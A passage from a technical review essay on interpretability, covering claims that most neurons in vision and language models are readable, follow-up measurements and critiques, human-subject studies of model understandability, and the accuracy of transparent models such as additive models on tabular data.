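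Researchers used to study such neurons mainly through *feature visualization*, in which an algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, explains how this can mislead. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tends to add whiskers and fur as it raises the activation, and a person looking at the result concludes that the neuron detects animals. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron. They also looked at what makes the activation strongly negative.

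On their reading, neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spreading jets of a fireboat all activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels inhibit it. The supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car seen from the front fits that description, and later layers direct the signal towards either cars or dogs. The superposition account requires a later neuron that recovers the car from the combination, but Cammarata found none, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

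"V shape" is a broad category, and anyone who looks long enough at a handful of pictures can usually find something they share. Still, this interpretation is better than a guess, because it accounts for the fireboats, which have nothing to do with cats or cars, and predicts what should suppress the neuron as well as what should activate it. Someone could check both predictions on new photographs.

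### Retraining InceptionV1

Re-reading two examples did not make the rest of InceptionV1 interpretable. When researchers first studied the model, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow". He trained a version with newer design improvements, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

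Better tools account for some of this, because the old figure came from the old visualizations, but not all of it. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy.

Designers of image networks had adopted these improvements since 2014 to help deep layers learn. Cammarata's summary credits them as a group, and 高 mentions only ConvNeXt, a 2022 image classifier, as an example of modern design. ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in many ways, including connections that carry a block's input around it and a different method of normalizing activations. So the retraining is good evidence that architecture affects readability, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

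This result supports premise 3, since a change of architecture made a network easier to read. But it also weakens the case for interpretable design, because the changes had nothing to do with interpretability. If designers who only want better learning get readable neurons as a side effect, there is less need for special architectures, and less reason to expect interpretable networks to be less capable. Cammarata went further in replies that 高 reports, saying that better models are generally easier to interpret. That is far from settled, since researchers who scored the units of many image classifiers had earlier found that more accurate models had less readable units.

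Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. In a more extreme test, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten were readable. One responded to curves and rings in general, taking the place of about ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

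Based on the toy model of superposition, one would expect unrelated features to share neurons when there are so few. One likely reason for the difference is that the toy model's features were mostly independent, and the network lost accuracy for each one it failed to reproduce. A real classifier can merge curves at different angles and lose only some detail. The ten-neuron experiment is also a fairly easy test of Cammarata's position, because curves appear in most photographs and even the toy model didn't overlap features that were active most of the time. The small versions of the whole network are better evidence because they include late layers, where features are rarer.

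### Language models and recursive generalization

Neurons in language models had seemed even less interpretable than those in InceptionV1. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer transformer in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

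Cammarata's new estimates are for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Most current language models compute a neuron's activation as the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a *pole*. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

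Counting each pole separately makes neurons look a little more interpretable than they are, because a neuron that responds to one subject when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. If the poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main role at each pole, and many of those would have two different roles. This doesn't matter to someone who knows the sign of the activation, but one meaning per pole is a weaker claim than one meaning per neuron.

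Cammarata attributes the offshoots to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives a longer chain from an image model, where a neuron for rapeseed flowers began responding to yellow things, then round things, then dogs in flower fields, and later broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would conclude that the network had put two unrelated things in one neuron.

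A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so this explanation could be used to justify any mixture unless there is evidence for the steps in between. Researchers can test it by saving copies of a model during training, since the intermediate meanings should appear in the right order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

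Even if he is right about the cause, a person reading the model still can't tell from the "diy" neuron's activation alone whether it means a sound or a home repair. Unlike in superposition, however, the alternatives are related, so an analyst has some chance of guessing them and using the context or other neurons to decide between them.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Cammarata's essay is informal, and he calls it a working hypothesis. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

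They began by asking how many neurons matter at any one moment. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss (the average error of its predictions) by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later computation comes from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range, and those are also the activations that people find easiest to describe.

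Tigges and colleagues next sorted each neuron's strong activations by their role. They traced which earlier neurons caused an activation and which later ones used it, then grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

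Agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it, which the researchers tested in three ways.

| Test | What the description had to support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telling passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Estimating strong activations token by token | Recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation |
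| Synthesis | Writing text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

In the simulation test, the researchers ablated a neuron and measured how much the model's performance dropped. They then filled in a judge model's estimates of the neuron's activations, based on its description, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. This test is stricter than the usual way to score SAE labels, which is to correlate estimated activations with true ones, because it weights each error by its effect on the model.

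The 95% figure is the least impressive of the three. Random text is easy to tell apart from a passage about Colorado, so a description could pass the test while being wrong about exactly which passages activate the neuron. The same accuracy would also be less useful in actual monitoring. If a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind, the judge would flag about 50 passages wrongly for each one it flagged correctly.

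Synthesis is harder to pass by luck, because a wrong description would rarely lead to text that beats every passage in a large corpus.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Tigges and colleagues looked at a neuron's causes and effects together. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, focuses on the effects. An MLP neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and Shone and Dunlap read that direction with Anthropic's Jacobian lens.

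One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the name "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone, and an automatic description of those inputs doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Because this rate is per case, a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, and changing an answer usually required changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts.

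In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE latents had performed worse than linear probes. Neurons did better at steering, where they roughly matched trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

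None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it occurs in the residual stream, where dimensions are scarcer. She thinks that overlap in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. If she is right, even readable neurons pass information through a residual stream that is hard to read, and attention layers also take their input from it.

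### Larger models use more neurons

The 92.2% figure comes from one model, and Tigges and colleagues left its shared expert, which runs on every token, unchanged. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

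The same study measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The table gives the smallest and largest model in each dense family.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
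| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. These counts are far above the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement. One method sets the remaining neurons to zero and the other sets them to their averages, but most of the gap probably reflects how much else a model computes while it chooses a verb.

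inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models. In two of them, neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens, and sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm had nearly the same effect. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

### Thresholds, texts and baselines

Cammarata acknowledges that any percentage of readable neurons depends on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It is a matter of judgement whether that neuron has one job or three, and whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. He included a score partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he warns against relying on its exact value. The ablation results partly address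 the concern about weak activations, since removing most of them reduces the model's performance only modestly on average, though the average could hide larger drops on unusual inputs.

The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about surprising behaviour, and a description that works on ordinary web text may fail when behaviour is surprising, as SAE latents did on unfamiliar harmful requests. The post also suggests a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

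Some apparent explanations may be artifacts of the methods used to find them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain-scanning study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that common interpretability methods, including SAEs and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in the same trained model. Running the whole procedure on an untrained model would instead test whether agents can find a convincing explanation for anything.

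### Readable parts and an understood whole

Several well-known researchers doubted that the essay changed much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

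Potts and Hilton were responding to the essay before the November measurements appeared. Those measurements provide evidence for what had been criticized as only a hunch, at least for the models tested. They are less relevant to Hilton's objection. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a person can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer. ARC's researchers can look at every neuron in their very small networks and still struggle to explain how a whole network works.

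*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata conceded in his reply that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

The published tests also leave that question open, because they mostly examine neurons one at a time. Recovering 73% of the damage from one ablated neuron is a good result, but the remaining errors could add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once. Anthropic's transcoders did poorly on a test of that kind when they ran without corrections. A comparable test for neurons would replace every activation in a layer with a value predicted from that neuron's written description, then do the same in several layers, and measure how quickly the model's output got worse.

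## Experiments with people using simple and complex models

Tigges and colleagues used language models to write and test descriptions of neurons. To find out whether a simpler model is easier for people to understand, researchers have to run experiments with people.

A person who understands a model might be able to *simulate* it (predict its output), know when to follow it, or detect its mistakes. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. In the bird-identification study in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants could name the right species without foreseeing that the model would get it wrong, or foresee the model's error without knowing the species.

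### Two inputs or eight, shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and was shown either with its coefficients or as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models made the same predictions on ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

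The first experiment had 1,250 participants, split about evenly among these four groups and a fifth group with no model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new ones, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were clearly the best at simulating their model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions. People who saw all the coefficients of the eight-input model were the worst at simulating it, behind even those who saw no coefficients.

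To test whether people would catch the model's mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see that coefficient corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

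The other two experiments suggest that this happened because the coefficients drew people's attention away from the apartment itself. When 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw any model, seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting errors. In the last experiment, with 800 people, the harm returned, but it disappeared for participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A better interface can therefore remove the harm, but even with the warning, people who saw the coefficients were no better at catching errors than people who didn't.

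The participants were members of the public with a few minutes of practice on one linear model. An auditor with more time might benefit more from a readable model. The researchers found the misleading apartments by noticing in the coefficients how much weight the model gave to bathrooms.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Models can be complex in ways other than having many inputs. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied several kinds of complexity separately in six experiments. They recruited 900 people, of whom 367 passed the practice questions and other checks. Participants used handwritten if-then rules to decide which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so prior knowledge didn't help.

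| Addition to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One new concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | About 2 seconds |
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more repetition of an input | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |

A concept here was a combination of conditions that several rules used, such as "tired or hungry". People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the combination was written out in each rule than when it was named and defined separately. A tidier description can therefore take longer to use. This supports Gauderis and colleagues' decision to count the effort of relating a model's components to ideas people already have, as well as the number of components. It also means that a circuit's size is a poor guide to how long someone will need to follow it if its parts stand for unfamiliar things.

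None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and had excluded those who failed the practice questions, so the added difficulty probably slowed people down instead of causing more errors. The longest rule sets had only about ten lines, and much longer ones might well cause errors.

In five of the six experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether changing one input would affect the answer than to simulate the system. They also made more mistakes on these what-if questions, which people checking a model for safety or fairness often need to answer.

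### Whether larger vision models are easier to read

If neurons become hard to interpret because a network has too few of them, larger networks should be easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine image models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a version of ConvNeXt with 89 million.

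More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

People scored about 80% for every model when the examples were real photographs. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt was slightly harder. This is evidence against Cammarata's view that better models are generally easier to interpret. It doesn't contradict his retraining experiment, which kept the size and training data fixed and used newer visualizations.

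The 80% scores also came from the easiest possible test, where the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activations. Scores dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images, which shows that people had learned to recognize a unit's most extreme cases but not how it usually behaves.

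In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with the task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which should have left people guessing. Participants still scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. In the original study, participants had scored 83% on the first model and 80% on the second, but the second is ahead when these baselines are subtracted.

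In the replacement task, participants saw examples of a feature, then either clicked where it would appear in a new image or described it in words, so they had no wrong option to eliminate. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering six vision transformers. They used SAE latents instead of neurons, so the results partly reflect how well the SAEs worked.

On the clicking task, where random guessing would score 50, a model trained on labelled images scored 86. Four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Performance on other vision tasks didn't predict readability, but features confined to a small part of the image were easier to read. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored 79.6, compared with 71 for its predecessor DINOv2. Six models are too few to establish the cause, but this is a hint that training can make features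 more readable without making the model less capable.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task and their descriptions of its features agreed least with one another.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A user deciding whether to accept a prediction needs an explanation that looks different when the model is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations meet this need in 19 studies with 50 people each. The studies compared GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights important parts of an image, with three models that are interpretable by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from training images, called *prototypes*.

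In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct one, which they had a 25% chance of guessing. The table gives the results for photographs of birds, without the species names. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

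| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the right answer from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, though they accepted somewhat fewer with the interpretable designs than with GradCAM. When people could compare four explanations, they did best with GradCAM. But on photographs the model had misclassified, people using GradCAM picked the true species only 26.4% of the time, compared with 32.0% for people using BagNet. The researchers did not run this version for the prototype models.

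ProtoTree did poorly even though people understood its structure. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, but their judgements of whether a patch resembled a prototype had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's. They could follow each step of the tree but couldn't tell why the model had taken it. In Lipton's terms, the model was not decomposable, because its parts lacked an intuitive meaning.

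The comparison between methods is only rough. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the activation values that prototype models use and didn't follow how they actually classify an image. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. For example, ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, but participants made only the last two decisions themselves. The design's guarantee of faithfulness is of little use to people if the full explanation overwhelms them and the simplified one leaves out what the model does.

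Participants still valued explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. People may therefore accept considerably less accuracy in exchange for explanations, but this is weak evidence that the explanations are worth the lost accuracy, given how often participants accepted wrong predictions.

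### Recent tests of concept-based and sparse models

Few studies have tested how people make decisions with concept bottleneck models, and the earlier ones were small. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. The models used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

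| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the model's concepts along with its prediction did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but it may have helped them catch the model's errors. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction. In the sparrow experiment, people changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, so they were using the editing feature as intended.

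About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which is barely significantly better than with the prediction alone (p = 0.049). But people who chose to use the feature may also have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding participants who never changed concepts made no such difference for emails.

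In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 others, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack. Among the dermatology participants, those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time and the rest 78.0%, a negligible difference in so small a group.

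Blackjack players agreed with the model 86.7% of the time when they changed its concepts and 77.1% when they didn't, with no significant gain in accuracy. The higher agreement is not clear evidence of trust, because changing a concept can change the model's recommendation, and the study counted agreement with either the old recommendation or a new one. Some players may have adjusted the model until its recommendation matched their own choice.

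Sparse models show users fewer concepts, but those concepts may be wrong. In Panousis and Marcos (2026), *Clarity*, one bird classifier used only about six of its 312 concepts on each photograph, and about 82% of the concepts it used did not match the labels. Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people the concepts that various models had used on 30 images and asked whether each classification was correct. People's trust depended strongly on whether the concepts were accurate, but sparsity alone predicted it poorly. Average trust was slightly lower for the more accurate models, so trust was a poor guide to which model to rely on.

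Older work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, is more favourable to sparsity. According to *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Murphy and colleagues found in 2012 that people's precision on an interpretability test rose from 46.33% with dense vectors to 92.33% with sparse ones. The two kinds predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well. However, this result concerns the meaning of single dimensions, not how a model combines them to reach a decision.

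### Cheaper substitutes for human tests

Experiments with people are slow, which limits what researchers can test. The study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) began with 21 participants and covered only two SAE latents, which took people 25 minutes on average. Researchers therefore often use the number of rules, active concepts or connections as a proxy for understanding. These counts make designs easy to compare, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a model with fewer inputs could be easier to simulate without helping people use it better.

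Language models can also take the place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models may bypass the explanation, since a capable one can often work out the answer from the input alone. A high score would then reflect the language model's own ability rather than the quality of the explanation.

Barez and colleagues propose separate tests in which people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, identify the cause of an error, and suggest a fix that researchers then try. No comparable experiment seems to exist for weight-sparse language models. Researchers could show one group the circuit for a behaviour in a sparse model, show another group the circuit for the same behaviour in an equally capable dense model, and compare how well the groups do on each test.

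## Accuracy of transparent models on tables and images

The participants in Kim and colleagues' study were willing to give up several percentage points of accuracy for a model with explanations. Premise 4 of the argument for simpler architectures concerns how much accuracy people have to give up. Researchers have compared transparent and opaque models longest on tables, such as medical or credit records, where every column has a meaning. Images are a harder test because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

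### Adding up a risk score

An additive model, also called a *generalized additive model* (GAM), adds a baseline to one curve for each input. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total F is usually the log-odds, which converts to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). Here is an invented example for a patient with pneumonia:

| Term | Contribution to the risk of death |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 80 | +0.4 |
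| Fast breathing | +0.8 |
| Normal temperature | −0.1 |
| Cancer | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.6 |

The baseline alone gives a risk of 10%, and the total gives 35%. A doctor can see that fast breathing matters most for this patient and check whether the whole breathing curve makes sense.

In this model, cancer adds 0.5 at every age. If cancer is a worse sign in young patients than in old ones, the model needs a term for the pair:

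F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here f₀ is the baseline, each fᵢ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of inputs. A person can read a pair term from a heat map. If the term for age and cancer is −0.2 for this patient, the total falls to −0.8 and the risk to 31%.

The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. Thirty inputs give 30 curves but 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a triple does not fit on a flat plot. Designers therefore keep only a few pairs. They fit the curves first, look for the pairs that best account for the remaining errors, and use held-out data to decide how many to include. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a model of this type that builds its curves and heat maps from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Leaving out the larger combinations reduces accuracy when an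 outcome depends on many inputs at once, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) acknowledges.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma example that Lipton used comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for harmful requests) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are all straight lines.

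The researchers still chose logistic regression for patients, because a separate program that learned readable rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, but it came from the intensive care that hospitals usually gave patients with asthma. The researchers knew how to correct a neural network for asthma, but they worried that it had learned similar rules that nobody had noticed, such as a lower risk for pregnant women.

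About twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model with pairwise terms on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It also associated asthma with lower risk, and its graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk about this work, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody knew this because the rule-learning program had no rule about chest pain. This illustrates Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another, since a readable model can miss what the opaque one has learned.

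The graphs also exposed a problem with the data. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape. When the researchers investigated, they found no recorded values between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it, but the data can't show how high the new risk should be because so many of the asthma patients received intensive care. The model needs repair only for some uses. In the slides for Caruana (2022), *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but not for a doctor choosing a treatment.

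The readable model was also at least as accurate as most of its competitors. The table gives the AUC for predicting pneumonia deaths and for predicting which of a hospital's patients would return within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
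| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so they were probably about as accurate as the additive model with pairwise interactions.

The pneumonia model was easier to read than the readmission model. It had 46 curves and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of variables, so a doctor could look at all 56 graphs. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to the risk for each of three patients.

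### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin thinks results like these are normal for tables. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He also believed that accurate models had to be complex. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief.

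The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is close to the lowest possible. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as

R(ε) = {f ∈ 𝓕 : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where 𝓕 is the class of models under consideration, L is the expected error, f* is the best model and ε is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time.

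Suppose the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one is large enough to include a complex model and every model within a certain distance of it. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones, so a simple model may lie within that distance. If one does, it is also nearly as accurate as the best model.

Noise makes large Rashomon sets more likely. An outcome is noisy if it varies even among cases with identical inputs, as loan defaults and deaths do. Complex models fitted to noisy data tend to do badly on new cases, so analysts use simpler classes of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well. Noise also makes good models hard to tell apart. If a model is right on 80% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error of that figure is about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than many of the improvements researchers report.

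When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data. Correcting those mistakes made the simple models more accurate than the black boxes had been, she told AIhub in August 2026. She also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and found that his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. In the same interview, she said that the data for many decisions about loans, criminal risk and health care are too noisy to support complex models, and that she and her collaborators had proved this kind of result "under very general conditions".

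The theory doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular table, because the Rashomon set may be too small or the simple class may approximate the good models badly. Noise also matters less as data accumulate. With a million test cases, the standard error in the example falls to 0.04 percentage points, and a complicated pattern that noise would hide in a thousand records may become learnable. Finding the simple model can also be difficult. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing a whole Rashomon set is generally intractable, although Rudin's group has done it for sparse decision trees.

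Having many good models also limits what someone can learn from reading one of them. As Rudin points out, a variable that is important in one good model may be unimportant in another. Two equally accurate models may also give different predictions about whether the same defendant is likely to reoffend, so the defendant's score depends partly on an arbitrary choice of model. A readable model shows the reasons for the score but doesn't make that choice less arbitrary.

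### Recent benchmarks on tables

Caruana and colleagues' two datasets and Rudin's examples could be favourable cases, so broader comparisons matter. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 137 tables with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best on the numerical outcomes, while no method was consistently best on the yes-or-no outcomes. Methods that explicitly search for sparse models took much longer to train. The benchmark includes no opaque models, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by using transparent ones, but the paper cites an earlier comparison of additive models that found strong evidence against a trade-off. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes EBMs as competitive with random forests and boosted trees,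 based on a benchmark in the documentation of the software that implements EBMs.

Opaque models have improved, however. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model, including EBMs, on 51 realistic tables selected from 1,053. Boosted trees remained strong, and the best neural networks matched or beat them when the researchers tuned many versions and combined their predictions. *Tabular foundation models* did best on small tables. These networks are trained in advance on many tables, then take a new table's training rows as input and predict the missing outcomes without further training. The 2025 comparison included three of them, and by May 2026 the benchmark had seven, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026).

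TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, where a gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win about ten times for every loss. Elo is a poor measure of how much less capable a transparent model is. A transparent model that lost on every table by a tiny margin would rank far below the winner, although few users would notice the difference.

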